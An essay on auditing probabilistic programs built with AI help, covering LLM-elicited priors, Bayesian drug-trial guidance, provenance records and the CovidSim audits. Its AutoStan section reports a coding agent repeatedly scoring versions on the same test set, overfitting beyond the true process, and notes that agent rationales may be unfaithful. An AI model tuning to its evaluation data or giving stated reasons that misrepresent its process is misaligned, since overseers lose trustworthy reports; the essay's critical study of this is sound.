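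| Subject | Points only people raised | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 | The report never explains how it identifies a "peak rodent year" |
| Interpretation of results | 77 | The report blames the fitting procedure when the data may simply not determine a parameter |
| Presentation | 60 | A plot labelled as differenced data shows differenced logarithms |
| Ways to improve the model | 40 | Several epidemic waves call for extra groups in the model |
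| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 | The report doesn't explain how its dataset decides that an election was free and fair |

In one project, the data showed a sudden spike in cases in the US state of Georgia. A reviewer searched the news and found that about 12,000 of the cases came from a single facility catching up on its reporting. An auditor would want a similar explanation for the 17 faults on day thirteen. The example doesn't establish that people are better at this kind of work, because the agents had no internet access and couldn't have found the article.

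Only 6 per cent of the points that people alone raised drew on subject knowledge, but the reviewers were statistics students commenting on epidemics, finance and elections. An epidemiologist might have raised many more such points. The researchers also verified only a selection of the AI findings, so nobody knows how many of the dozen extra points per project would survive a careful check. An auditor who receives fifteen points from an AI reviewer has to check them, which takes time the auditor could spend reading the model.

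### The experiment that is missing

A limited search found no experiment in which domain experts audited probabilistic programs written by AI. The Michigan study used the right kind of model, but students wrote and reviewed the models. The TLA⁺ comparison involved specialists and AI-written models but did not measure how many errors the specialists found.

Xu and colleagues' pairs of faulty and correct programs provide much of the material for a direct test, but they are mostly generic regressions and counts. Someone would have to turn them into models of things the participants know, such as power lines or hospital beds. If nearly all the programs were faulty, or nearly all correct, a reviewer could score well by giving every program the same verdict. Researchers should therefore report separately how often people approve sound programs and how often they approve faulty ones. Siu and colleagues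 suggest asking people to choose the valid specification from several, which may reduce the tendency to approve, and the same could work for programs.

Such a test could also give one group of experts only the code and the data, while another group also gets the reasons for the modelling choices and the sources of the priors.

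## Tracing where the priors came from

The experts who also got the sources would have an advantage when judging priors, because the code for a prior looks the same wherever its numbers came from. Suppose a hospital tested its backup generator ten times and it started five times. This invented PyMC program estimates the probability that it starts:

```python
with pm.Model() as generator:
    p = pm.Beta("p", alpha=18, beta=2)
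    starts = pm.Binomial("starts", n=10, p=p, observed=5)
```

The beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1, and its two parameters work like counts of earlier successes and failures. After *k* successes in *n* trials, the update is simple addition:

$$\text{Beta}(a,\, b) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k)$$

A Beta(18, 2) prior counts as much as 20 earlier tests with 18 successes. The ten real tests, five of them successes, update it to Beta(23, 7), which gives an estimate of 23/30, or 0.77. With a uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), which treats every probability as equally likely, the same tests give an estimate of 0.50.

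An auditor can't tell from the program alone whether 0.77 is reasonable. If the hospital's log shows 18 starts in 20 earlier attempts, the generator has started 23 times out of 30, and 0.77 is the observed success rate. If an engineer chose the prior from experience with similar generators, an auditor could ask how similar they were and why that experience counts twice as much as the tests. If a language model supplied the prior, the 20 earlier attempts may never have happened, and there would be no record to check.

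### Asking a language model for a prior

Statisticians call the process of turning someone's knowledge into a prior "elicitation". *LLM-Prior* (Huang, 2025) used Google's Gemini to do this for a coin. The prompt included a sentence about the coin and asked for the two parameters of a beta prior, with no explanation. When the sentence expressed "quite confident" belief in a fair coin, Gemini returned Beta(5, 5), which carries as much weight as ten flips. Eight heads in ten flips then moved the most probable value from 0.5 to 0.67. Someone else might take "quite confident" to mean Beta(50, 50), and the same flips would then have moved the value only to 0.53. The response contains no reason for choosing ten flips over a hundred. The knowledge about the coin came entirely from Huang's sentence, which Gemini translated into numbers, so an auditor would need to see that sentence.

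In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2024) drew priors from a language model's existing knowledge. One of their regressions predicts urinary tract infections in people with dementia from sensors in their homes. They asked the model for a mean and a standard deviation for each coefficient, using 100 rephrased prompts, and combined the answers into one distribution. With this prior, the regression reached its peak accuracy about 220 days earlier in the study than with an uninformative prior. They requested only numbers, so the record contains 100 pairs of numbers for each coefficient but no reasons for them.

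In *Using Large Language Models to Suggest Informative Prior Distributions in Bayesian Statistics*, Riegler, Hellton and colleagues (2025) asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for two sets of priors for a regression on heart disease, with a justification for every parameter and a confidence score for each set. Their prompt told the model to describe how it would use its knowledge, "simulating the consultation of relevant literature or databases". All three cited real research, such as the Framingham Heart Study. An auditor could easily mistake this for a literature review. A simulated consultation shows at most what the model recalls about a study, so somebody still has to open the study and look for the number.

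All three models gave the right direction for every effect, but they judged their own uncertainty less well. Each put 60 or 65 per cent of its confidence in its narrower set of priors. For Claude and Gemini, the wider set agreed better with the data on average. ChatGPT's narrower set did better because its wider one was so vague.

One prior can also have two sources. Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, asked language models for the probability *q* of each outcome and then gave that answer the weight of α imaginary observations. If *c* is the number of times the outcome occurred in *n* real observations, the estimate is

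$$p = \frac{\alpha q + c}{\alpha + n}$$

With *q* = 0.9 and α = 20, this is the generator's Beta(18, 2) prior. The 0.9 would come from the language model and the 20 from whoever set α. In this example, the 20 causes most of the harm.

### How good the elicited numbers are

Beta(18, 2) puts 95 per cent of its probability between 0.74 and 0.99. The ranges that language models state are usually much too narrow. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked eleven language models 400 questions about population statistics, such as the percentage of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes, and required a 95 per cent interval with each answer. These intervals contained the true value only 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how long it was set to reason. Larger models did better, but longer reasoning didn't consistently help. *LLMs are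 Overconfident* (2025) reports a similar problem with rough estimation questions, where intervals requested at a higher confidence level were often no more likely to contain the answer.

Hobor and colleagues could correct most of the overconfidence by using questions whose answers they already knew to widen the intervals. They recommend at least 15 such questions for each model and subject. Someone asking about a hospital generator is unlikely to have that many.

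Those questions were about population statistics, and a regression coefficient is a different kind of quantity. Zou and Liu (2026), in *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, tested coefficients directly, on small samples where a prior matters most. They asked for a mean, a standard deviation and a one-sentence reason for each coefficient, and published every prompt and response. They compared the results with classical priors centred on zero, most of which let the data determine how strongly to pull the coefficients towards zero. Every method ran on the same 100 random splits of each dataset. With 20 training examples, the main results were:

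| Dataset | Prediction error, best classical prior | Prediction error, language model's prior | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York house sales, 2026 | 1.074 | 1.011 | −5.8% |
| California housing, partly simulated | 0.714 | 0.691 | −3.2% |
| Diabetes progression | 0.852 | 0.846 | −0.8% |
| California housing, real | 1.726 | 2.162 | +25% |

The New York priors came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and the others from Claude Opus 4.7. A few extreme test points cause most of the bad result in the last row, and without them the language model's prior does better than the classical ones. The gain in New York had disappeared by 100 training examples. Zou and Liu also used Gemini's priors on 18 outside problems chosen by a fixed rule. The priors clearly helped on six and were 9 to 57 per cent worse on four.

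The benefit depended on the feature names. When Zou and Liu replaced the names with labels like `feature_1`, Claude always returned a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in effect declining to guess. In the New York data, they gave the columns neutral names and attached the true descriptions to the wrong columns. Gemini's priors followed the descriptions in all 20 rearrangements. A mislabelled column can therefore produce a confident prior for the wrong quantity, and an auditor who sees only the corrected labels would struggle to work out why.

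Much of the remaining error came from estimating a slightly different quantity from the one the regression needed. House prices rise with the number of bedrooms, partly because larger houses have more of them. But a regression that includes floor area needs the effect of an extra bedroom in a house of the same size, which could be close to zero. The language models tended to give the overall relationship instead, so their one-sentence reason ("more bedrooms, higher price") could be true without supporting the number.

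Asking a model again doesn't help much, because its errors are nearly the same each time. They had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.99 across repeated answers and rephrased prompts, and 0.89 to 0.99 between the two companies' models. The average of 20 answers was no more accurate than a single answer. Suppose five rephrased prompts all return Beta(18, 2) for the generator. If the builder treats them as five independent experts and multiplies the distributions, the result is Beta(86, 6), which is equivalent to 92 tests and raises the estimate to 0.89. Averaging them gives Beta(18, 2) again. An auditor who reads "based on five elicitations" needs to know whether the builder multiplied or averaged.

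These results are limited because most of the detailed tests used only the small Gemini model and the regressions had at most ten features. Zou and Liu also said they would register their plan with a third party but didn't, although they froze the selection rule before retrieving any of the outside datasets.

### Data the language model has already seen

A statistician can avoid counting the same evidence twice by keeping track of which records went into the prior. But a language model's training data may have included the dataset without the model's users knowing.

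In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 parts of published tables and asked the models to continue them word for word. GPT-4 could consistently generate two famous datasets in full, one on iris flowers and one on wine. They found no sign of memorisation for tables released after the models' training. A positive result on such a test is strong evidence of memorisation, but a negative one is much weaker evidence against it, since a model may have memorised a table that nobody manages to extract.

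A model can also form a prior without remembering individual rows. An earlier paper with the same main title, *Elephants Never Forget* (2024), reports that models had learned how columns relate even in tables they could only partly reproduce. A regression prior describes those relations. Many tutorials also present well-known datasets alongside their fitted coefficients.

Capstick and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 could reproduce the opening rows of the heart disease and breast cancer tables exactly, but not random rows. They think this had little effect on their priors, because the prompts contained only feature names and a description. Their better evidence is that the priors also helped on the private infection dataset, which the models can't have seen. Riegler and colleagues used essentially the same heart disease table, and the priors from all three of their models gave age a far larger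 effect than it has in those data, so the models were evidently not just copying the fitted answer.

Double counting is a risk with public datasets, and nobody can say how large it is in a given case. The cleanest way to avoid it is to use data from after the language model's training, which is why Zou and Liu collected house sales from May and June 2026. Even new data can be counted twice if the language model sees it before setting the priors, which is an easier mistake to make. Huang's framework accepts data and figures as part of the prompt, and a coding agent that revises a model has usually looked at the data already. Two priors can also share a source, for example if an analyst takes one coefficient's prior from the Framingham study and a language model draws on the same study for another.

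### Testing the generator's prior

A prior predictive check simulates data from the prior alone and compares the simulations with the observed data. In PyMC, `pm.sample_prior_predictive()` runs the simulation. For the generator, it draws a probability from Beta(18, 2), simulates ten tests with that probability, and repeats. The generator starts five times or fewer in about 1 per cent of the simulated sets of tests, compared with 55 per cent under a uniform prior.

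The check shows that the prior and the tests conflict, but not which one is at fault. Riegler and colleagues point out that a prior isn't wrong merely because it disagrees with the data. The ten tests might have been run in a cold week with old fuel, while the prior describes normal conditions. To decide, the auditor needs to know where the 18 and the 2 came from.

A sensitivity analysis repeats the calculation with other plausible priors. If the hospital cares whether the generator starts more than 70 per cent of the time, the results are:

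| Prior | Weight in earlier tests | Estimate after 5 starts in 10 | Chance that the true rate is above 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(18, 2) | 20 | 0.77 | 81% |
| Beta(9, 1) | 10 | 0.70 | 53% |
| Beta(1, 1) | 2 | 0.50 | 8% |

The conclusion reverses between the first row and the last, so the decision depends on the prior, and someone has to justify that prior. With 500 starts in 1,000 tests, all three estimates would be between 0.50 and 0.51, and the source of the prior would hardly matter.

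When nobody can check the language model's numbers, Zou and Liu recommend mixing its prior with a vague one and letting the data determine the share of each. Suppose the prior for a generator starting is half Beta(18, 2) and half uniform, and the generator then starts exactly five times in ten attempts. That result has a probability of 0.8 per cent under Beta(18, 2) and 9.1 per cent under the uniform prior, so the share of Beta(18, 2) falls from 50 to 8 per cent. The estimated probability of starting becomes 0.52. In their outside tests, this kind of mixture was never more than 7.5 per cent worse than the best of the options they compared.

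None of these methods reliably detects double counting. Suppose the builder saw the five starts and five failures and chose Beta(5, 5) to match. The model would easily pass the prior predictive check, because five starts is the most likely result under this prior. The estimate would be 0.50, the same as with a uniform prior, and the mixture would favour the copied prior. Only the uncertainty would change, with a standard deviation of 0.11 instead of 0.14. An auditor could discover the problem from the record of how the builder chose the prior, but probably not from the tests.

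### Human experts and drug trials

Statisticians had procedures for eliciting priors from experts long before language models. One of the best known is SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework. In this kind of procedure, as Capstick and colleagues describe it, experts first learn to express judgements as probabilities, and the elicitors then fit a distribution to their answers. Zou and Liu count SHELF among the protocols that leave an audit trail. SHELF takes time and trained experts, which is much of the reason people ask a language model instead.

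Experts can be overconfident too, so following a protocol doesn't make their priors right. But it does give an auditor identifiable people to ask which generators they had in mind. With a language model, anyone can store the whole exchange and run the same prompt again. Zou and Liu stored theirs, so other researchers can trace each of their priors to a particular response. But a language model's stated prior may not be a stable belief. In AutoElicit's tests, when GPT-3.5 predicted outcomes directly, its predictions implied different coefficients from the ones it had given as priors.

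Drug regulators already deal with people who have a financial interest in a favourable prior. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued non-binding draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, and took comments until 13 March. It was still a draft on 5 June, when the trade newsletter Clinical Leader covered it in *FDA's Draft Guidance On Bayesian Methods* (2026).

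According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance On Modernizing Statistical Methods For Clinical Trials*, a summary for lawyers, the FDA wants the trial protocol to justify the prior fully, evaluate its influence, and include detailed support for any information borrowed from elsewhere. In one of the FDA's examples, the final trial of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, used a prior based on an earlier trial of the same product. Reviewers can examine an earlier trial and ask whether it is relevant. For example, the FDA's reviewers accepted companies' use of adult results to support diabetes drugs for children because the disease works similarly in both groups.

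Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, emphasises that companies should also evaluate in advance how often a design would lead to right and wrong conclusions, known as its operating characteristics. Suppose the hospital accepts the generator whenever its estimated chance of starting is above 0.7, but it really starts half the time. With the Beta(18, 2) prior, four starts in ten tests are enough, so the hospital would accept this bad generator 83 per cent of the time. With a uniform prior, the hospital would need eight starts and would accept the generator about 5 per cent of the time. It could calculate both figures before running any tests.

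### What to write down

An adequate prior record would let an auditor repeat this reasoning without having to ask the builder. For the generator it might look like this:

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Quantity, and what stays fixed | Chance of starting on demand, for this generator, in any weather |
| Distribution and weight | Beta(18, 2), worth 20 tests |
| Source of the centre | Language model, with its exact version and the date |
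| Source of the weight | The analyst, who set α to 20 without data |
| Full exchange | Prompt, feature names as the model saw them, settings and every response, including discarded ones |
| Reason given at the time | "Backup generators usually start about nine times in ten" |
| Sources that a person opened | None |
| Possible overlap with the data | Test results not in the prompt and never published |
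| How several answers were combined | Five rephrased prompts, averaged |
| Prior predictive check | Five or fewer starts in 1% of simulations |
| Sensitivity | Estimate falls from 0.77 to 0.50 with a uniform prior |
| Person responsible | The engineer who accepted the prior, and the date |

An auditor could reject this prior in a few minutes, mainly because of the fourth and seventh entries. Keeping such a record for every parameter would be tedious in a large model, but the sensitivity analysis shows which parameters are worth the effort. If replacing a prior with a much vaguer one doesn't change any decision, a line or two about it is probably enough.

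## Recording decisions and revisions

A prior record covers the numbers in the final version of a model, but an AI system may have written and discarded many versions before it. AutoStan is a good case for studying this history because Dürr published the score of every version in all six of his reported runs, 63 versions in total. In each run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, repeatedly revised a Stan model, guided by 56 lines of general instructions. The agent changed the model, ran a script that fitted it and scored it on held-out data, then kept or undid the change. It stopped after three changes in a row without an improvement, or after 20 versions.

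Each time the agent ran the scoring script, it also had to provide a note for a log on what it had changed, along with a rationale that referred to earlier versions. It wrote the rationale before it saw the new score, so it couldn't tailor the reason to the result. But it decided whether to keep the change after seeing the score, and the instructions didn't ask it to log a reason for that decision.

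### Fifteen versions of one regression

For the longest run, Dürr simulated 500 training points and 200 test points from a wavy curve, 2 sin(1.2*x*) + 0.3*x*, with noise that is strongest near *x* = 3. He created outliers by moving about 6 per cent of the training points up or down by 10 to 15 units, but left the test points unchanged. The agent's only information was that it had one continuous predictor and one continuous response.

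AutoStan reverses the sign of the held-out score, so lower is better. The true process scores 1.1442 on these test points.

| Version | Change | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Straight line with normal noise | 2.1589 | Start |
| 1 | Cubic curve; Student-t noise, which allows for outliers | 1.3181 | Yes |
| 2 | Sine wave plus a straight line | 1.3060 | Yes |
| 3 | A second sine wave | 1.3088 | No |
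| 4 | Noise level that varies with *x* | 1.2952 | Yes |
| 5 | More flexible noise level | 1.2854 | Yes |
| 6 | Quadratic term in the curve | 1.2859 | No |
| 7 | Frequency of the wave estimated from the data | 1.2844 | Yes |
| 8 | Mixture of ordinary points and outliers | 1.2635 | Yes |
| 9 | Spread of the outliers fixed at 10 | 1.2325 | Yes |
| 10 | Spread of the outliers estimated again | 1.3529 | No |
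| 11 | Still more flexible noise level | 1.2256 | Yes |
| 12 | Wave-shaped noise level | 1.2262 | No |
| 13 | "Seasonal" adjustment | 1.2258 | No |
| 14 | Student-t noise for the ordinary points | 1.2291 | No |

The final program, version 11, contains no record of the six changes that the agent tried and undid. A statistician might ask why the model needs a mixture when Student-t noise is a simpler way to deal with outliers. The table shows that versions 1 to 7 used Student-t noise and that the mixture improved on them by 0.05. In another run, on results from the German football league, the final program uses Poisson distributions for the goals, and an auditor might wonder about extra variance, as with the fault program. The agent tried a negative binomial distribution in version 2 and went back to Poisson because the score was 0.009 worse.

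A rejected version can also be closer to the truth than the one the agent kept. When the agent had only 68 training points from the same wavy process, it rejected a wave because a cubic curve scored better on the 30 test points. An auditor who knew the quantity should oscillate would want to reopen that decision.

Shorter accounts of the search tend to leave out some versions, especially rejected ones. The main text of Dürr's paper lists seven of the fifteen versions, none of them rejected. Its summary table gives 11 iterations for this run, but 11 is the number of the best version. The full list is in an appendix.

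### Where the 10 came from

From version 8 onwards, the model treats each point as an outlier with probability π and as an ordinary point otherwise:

$$p(y \mid x) = \pi\, N(y;\, \mu(x),\, s) + (1-\pi)\, N(y;\, \mu(x),\, \sigma(x))$$

Here *N* is the normal distribution's density, μ(*x*) the curve, σ(*x*) the ordinary noise level and *s* the spread of the outliers. In Stan, the version with a fixed spread comes down to something like this:

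```stan
target += log_mix(pi_out,
                  normal_lpdf(y[n] | mu[n], 10),         // outliers
                  normal_lpdf(y[n] | mu[n], sigma[n]));  // ordinary points
```

These lines give no reason for the 10. Dürr says the model had a problem called label switching. If the program estimates both spreads, nothing in it determines which component is for the outliers, so some chains may use the first component for them and others the second. Both assignments can fit the data about equally well. The chains then disagree, and R-hat, which should be close to 1, reached 1.52 in version 10. Fixing one of the spreads removes the ambiguity, and the agent chose the value 10 after inspecting the data.

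The full list doesn't quite match this account. The agent fixed the spread in version 9, and the R-hat of 1.52 came one version later, when it tried to estimate the spread again. That result is a good reason to have kept the spread fixed, but it can't be why the agent first fixed it. The agent presumably saw similar trouble in version 8, but an auditor would need that version's diagnostics to be sure.

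The list also includes no attempt with a constant other than 10, which describes the outliers poorly. They lie 10 to 15 units from the curve, whereas a normal distribution with a spread of 10 would put 68 per cent of them within 10 units. Because the test points include no outliers, the held-out score can hardly reveal this, and it penalises the model for expecting any. With π at 6 per cent, the penalty is about −ln 0.94 ≈ 0.06 per point, three-quarters of the gap between version 11 and the true process.

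Dürr acknowledges that an agent that bases a prior on the training data mixes up prior and likelihood. He accepts this where prediction is the goal, because the held-out data still provide a fair test. Anyone who wants genuine inference can replace such priors with their own before the final run. This is sensible advice, but following it requires knowing which numbers came from the data. The held-out test also doesn't cover the outliers here.

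### Scores that beat the truth

In a run with 20 groups of 40 training points, the true process gives each group its own average and all groups the same normal noise. The agent started with essentially this model and scored 1.4036, slightly better than the true process at 1.4039. It then gave each group its own noise level, switched to Student-t noise, and tightened the priors using the data, which lowered the score to 1.4014. Dürr attributes this to mild overfitting to the test set, which the agent had used to judge every version.

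The agent's control experiment also gave the wrong answer. To test whether Student-t noise was helping, the agent switched back to normal noise, and the score got worse by 0.0020, even though the true noise is normal. The agent ran the control on the same 200 test points on which Student-t noise had scored better before, so any chance pattern in those points affected both comparisons.

These gains are tiny. The improvement from 1.4036 to 1.4014 adds up to 0.44 over 200 points, so the final model assigns the whole test set only about 1.6 times the probability that the first version did (*e* to the power 0.44).

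Another run had 15 groups, each following its own straight line. In version 10, the agent added a kink to the lines at *x* = 0, and the score improved by 0.010 on 75 test points. The true process has no kink, but with real data a scientist might look for whatever changes at zero. Dürr argues that a human reviewer can always verify whether an improvement reflects insight or adaptation to the test set, because the code is readable. A reviewer can see the kink in the code, but Dürr knows it is spurious because he simulated the data himself. With real data, a reviewer would need strong knowledge of the subject or new measurements to tell.

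Some of this improvement is predictable from the number of attempts. Suppose that none of the agent's changes has any merit, and that each one shifts the score at random, up or down, with a standard deviation of *d*. If the agent keeps only the changes that help, the expected gain after *n* attempts is

$$\text{gain} \approx \frac{n\,d}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.4\,n\,d$$

where π is the usual 3.14. In the run with 20 groups, the agent tried seven changes, which typically moved the score by about 0.0009. The formula gives a gain of 0.0025, and the actual gain was 0.0022, so a series of worthless changes would have done about as well. After 100 such attempts, the expected gain would be 0.036, which is more than the agent achieved by fixing the spread of the outliers. An auditor can't do this calculation without the rejected versions, because they count towards *n* and help to determine *d*.

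The formula is crude, since complicated changes often do worse than random ones, and it can't identify which changes were lucky. In version 7 of the regression run, the agent let the data determine the frequency. The score improved by 0.0010, and the estimate was close to the true value of 1.2. In the run with groups, separate noise levels also improved the score by 0.0010, although the true process doesn't have them. Both runs used 200 test points, so a reader can't tell from the scores which change was correct.

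Dürr suggests cross-validation or changing the test set from time to time. An auditor could also hold back some data that the builder never sees and use it once, on the final version. *AgentBayes* (Farhang, Erickson and colleagues) describes a system that records scores and sampler diagnostics for every candidate, including those that failed to converge, and gives the full record to the agent that criticises the models. This is good practice for a revision record. But the software then picks the surviving candidate with the highest score, so the auditor still needs to know how many candidates there were.

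### Protocols and provenance graphs

Scientists who build simulations have had documentation standards for years. One of them, ODD (Overview, Design concepts, Details), is an outline for describing models that simulate many individuals, such as animals in a forest. It mainly covers the finished model, including its purpose, entities, order of events and starting conditions. TRACE is broader and asks modellers to document the whole study, including how they calibrated and validated the model. Ruscheinski, Wolpers and colleagues (2025) object in *SIMPROV* that such guidelines don't capture how a study's activities, sources and results relate to one another. For example, a modeller could list AutoStan's final score under "validation" without mentioning that the same 200 points had been used to choose the final version.

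A provenance graph records these relations. PROV-DM, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, has a relation for what an activity used and another for what it produced. Part of AutoStan's history would look like this:

```text
revision 9     used            version 8, training data, score of version 8
version 9      wasGeneratedBy  revision 9
evaluation 9   used            version 9, test data
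score 9        wasGeneratedBy  evaluation 9
```

Budde, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Relating simulation studies by provenance*, drew such graphs for models of Wnt signalling, a process that helps control how cells develop and plays a part in some cancers. They found 31 published simulation studies and worked through 19. Their graphs include research questions, assumptions, requirements and laboratory data as well as the models, and distinguish building, calibrating, validating and analysing a model.

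They had to reconstruct all this from the publications, and sometimes guess connections from context. The earliest of the 19 models, from 2003, assumes that the concentrations of three proteins stay constant because the cell breaks them down slowly. The publication mentions a laboratory experiment that found this, but doesn't show the data. It also compares the model with other measurements without saying how close a match had to be. Their graphs contain only the revisions that the original modellers considered essential, so many abandoned versions are probably lost.

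A graph can also support automatic checks. An earlier version of this scheme included a warning for using the same data to calibrate and validate a model. Budde and colleagues note that choosing between entire models can count as calibration. By that definition, AutoStan calibrated on the test data each time it decided whether to keep or undo a change, and software could flag the final score without anyone having to understand the model.

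A study is easier to record while it is happening. Ruscheinski and colleagues built a code editor plugin and a small Python library that do this in the background. When they rebuilt a model of how mRNA gets into cells, the software produced a graph with 153 nodes and 342 connections. The graph even included a change that caused an error and left an empty results file. The software can merge repeated steps to make the graph readable. But the modeller had to enter by hand which publication supported which assumption, and that one model was an adapted copy of another. The software leaves incomplete steps out of the graph and puts them in an error log, so an auditor should request that log too.

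When AI agents build the model, much of the missing material already exists as text. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026) argues that a record should explain why a workflow took a particular path, and points to PROV-AGENT, an extension of the same standard that adds an agent's prompts, responses and decisions to the graph. *Multi-Agent Systems for Traceable Bayesian Workflow* (Sun, Gordon and Ge, 2026) describes agents that write, run and revise probabilistic programs, and reports that the system generates complete audit trails. Those trails can contain only what the agents and software wrote down, though, so they may not explain why an agent picked a number after glancing at a plot.

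Full logs can also be too long to be useful. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) point out in *LEDGER* that reviewers still have to work out which of an agent's many actions matter for a particular conclusion. Their software links each claim to the actions, files and checks that support it. *StructureClaw* (2026), a system for structural engineering, has a stricter rule that a numerical claim needs a calculation or a recorded check in the trace, and a written report doesn't count as evidence that the calculation took place.

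Such links would help an auditor, but a correctly linked conclusion can still be false. For example, AutoStan's agent could properly link "Student-t noise improves the model" to the control experiment in the run with groups. The score did get worse in that experiment, but the conclusion is wrong.

### Whether the stated reason is the real one

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that led to the answer. Most of their tests examine chain-of-thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before it answers, rather than the one-line rationales an agent puts in a log. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides the tests into three groups. Contextual tests change the prompt or the written reasoning and check whether the answer changes accordingly. Parametric tests change the model itself, for example by making it unlearn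 a step in its reasoning. Mechanistic tests compare the written reasoning with the model's internal activity.

Turpin, Michael, Perez and Bowman reported in 2023 that chain-of-thought explanations can be unfaithful, but it is harder to establish how often this happens. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that the cases in which researchers know the right verdict come from particular tasks, which limits how well the results carry over to others. It also finds that contextual and parametric faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so a good result on one kind of test can't replace the other kind. Researchers also disagree about what should count as unfaithful. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) cites one paper on how much the results depend on the classifier used to judge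 the reasoning, and another arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint in the prompt that influenced the answer.

An auditor therefore has no reliable error rate to apply to a rationale like "fix the spread to stop label switching". The auditor could, however, test AutoStan in context by restarting it several times from version 8, sometimes with the real diagnostics and sometimes with diagnostics edited to look healthy. If the agent fixed the spread and cited label switching in both cases, the rationale would be doubtful. This would show how the agent tends to behave, but it wouldn't establish why the agent made the original change.

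For many decisions, the language model's real reason doesn't matter much, because anyone can check the decision directly. For example, anyone can fit versions 8, 9 and 10 and see whether the chains agree only when the spread is fixed. Automatic tests make this easier. One test by Jarma and colleagues checks whether the posterior has a single peak, which label switching could violate. Another simulates data with known parameter values and checks whether the model recovers them. Jarma and colleagues note that 14 of their 17 tests could in theory give a different result on unchanged code, so the record should include the random seed and the number of repetitions.

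A 2014 study of gene expression shows why outsiders need the data as well as the reasons for a model. A year later, Gilad and Mizrahi-Man found that the study had confounded species with sequencing batch, which undermined its conclusions. The researchers' sincere reasons for their model would not have revealed this.

Stated reasons are most useful as leads and where nobody tested an alternative. When Dürr removed all the labels from the football data, the agent still wrote a model with attacking and defensive strengths. He asked why, and it replied that 18 entities and whole numbers from 0 to 7 had to mean football. Whether or not the agent actually reasoned this way, an auditor who reads the reply knows to check that the data really are football results, an assumption nobody could guess from column names like `unit_a` and `count_a`.

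### An entry for version 9

A useful entry would combine the agent's reason with evidence that an auditor can rerun. For the version that introduced the 10, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | Version 8, score 1.2635 |
| Change | The outlier spread becomes the constant 10 instead of an estimated parameter |
| Reason, written before the run | To stop label switching |
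| Evidence for the reason | R-hat and plots of the chains for version 8 (the published table omits them) |
| Source of the number | The agent's inspection of the training data (the paper doesn't specify which values or plots) |
| Result | Score 1.2325, an improvement of 0.031 per point on 200 test points |
| Uses of the test data so far | Ten |
| Decision | Kept by the agent |
| Alternatives | Estimating the spread again: version 10, score 1.3529, R-hat 1.52. Other constants: none tried |
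| What the score doesn't test | The size of the outliers, because the test data contain none |
| Files for a rerun | Both model files, the data, the scoring command, the random seed and the software versions |

Software could fill in most of these fields, but the agent or a person would have to record where the number came from and what the score doesn't test. An auditor who reads those two fields would probably change the 10 to 12 or 15 and refit the model. Fitting took up to 50 minutes per version on Dürr's laptop.

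## Audits of large models built by people

An auditor can read AutoStan's final regression in a few minutes and refit it with a different constant in less than an hour. Governments and banks depend on models that people have written over many years, and these can be thousands of times longer. Outsiders have had to judge several of these models, and because they couldn't read everything, they had to choose what to examine.

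### CovidSim

CovidSim, from Imperial College London, simulates individual people as they infect one another. Neil Ferguson's group developed it from their earlier model of pandemic influenza. They used it to predict coronavirus deaths and demand for intensive care in a paper known as Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, a week before the UK's first lockdown. Ferguson wrote on Twitter that month that the code was thousands of lines of undocumented C, which he had written more than 13 years earlier.

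Imperial then published a cleaned-up version. Programmers who looked at it complained that it was hard to follow, had few tests, and could give different results for the same inputs and random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws. The last complaint was serious, because a run with a fixed seed should be exactly repeatable. But none of this showed whether the figures in Report 9 were wrong. Untidy code can still calculate the right numbers, and the average over many runs may hardly change even if single runs aren't repeatable.

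Stephen Eglen, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge, had co-founded Codecheck, a service that independently runs researchers' code to see whether it reproduces their results. According to the University of Cambridge, he re-ran all the simulations on a faculty supercomputer, with help from Kacper Kornet. His certificate is dated 29 May, about ten weeks after the report. Imperial College London's *Codecheck confirms reproducibility of COVID-19 model results* quotes his conclusion that he could reproduce the results.

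Eglen ran the new version of the code, not the one that had produced Report 9 in March. A reader of a later paper on CovidSim, *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, asked whether anyone had compared the two versions on a broader set of scenarios. The reader was concerned that a rewrite can add or remove behaviour that appears only under very specific conditions. Matching the report's main results doesn't rule out such changes.

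Imperial College London later described Codecheck as having confirmed the "reproducibility and quality" of the code. The certificate supports only the claim of reproducibility, because rerunning the code in Cambridge would have repeated an error such as closing the wrong simulated schools.

Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020), four physicists at the University of Edinburgh, also tested the inputs. In *Reproducing the long term predictions from Imperial College CovidSim Report 9*, they reproduced the March predictions and then compared the model with what had happened since. They found that CovidSim would have given a good forecast if Imperial had assumed a higher R0, the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. Report 9 mostly used 2.4, and the Edinburgh group later put the better value at about 3.5. In the sixth round of infection, one initial case leads to about 190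 new cases at 2.4 and about 1,840 at 3.5.

Any reader could easily find the R0 of 2.4 in the report, but recognising that it was too low required data on how fast the epidemic was growing, which were scarce in early March. The Edinburgh result also does not prove that the rest of the model was right, because a higher R0 could compensate for an error elsewhere that slowed the simulated epidemic.

### Choosing what to inspect

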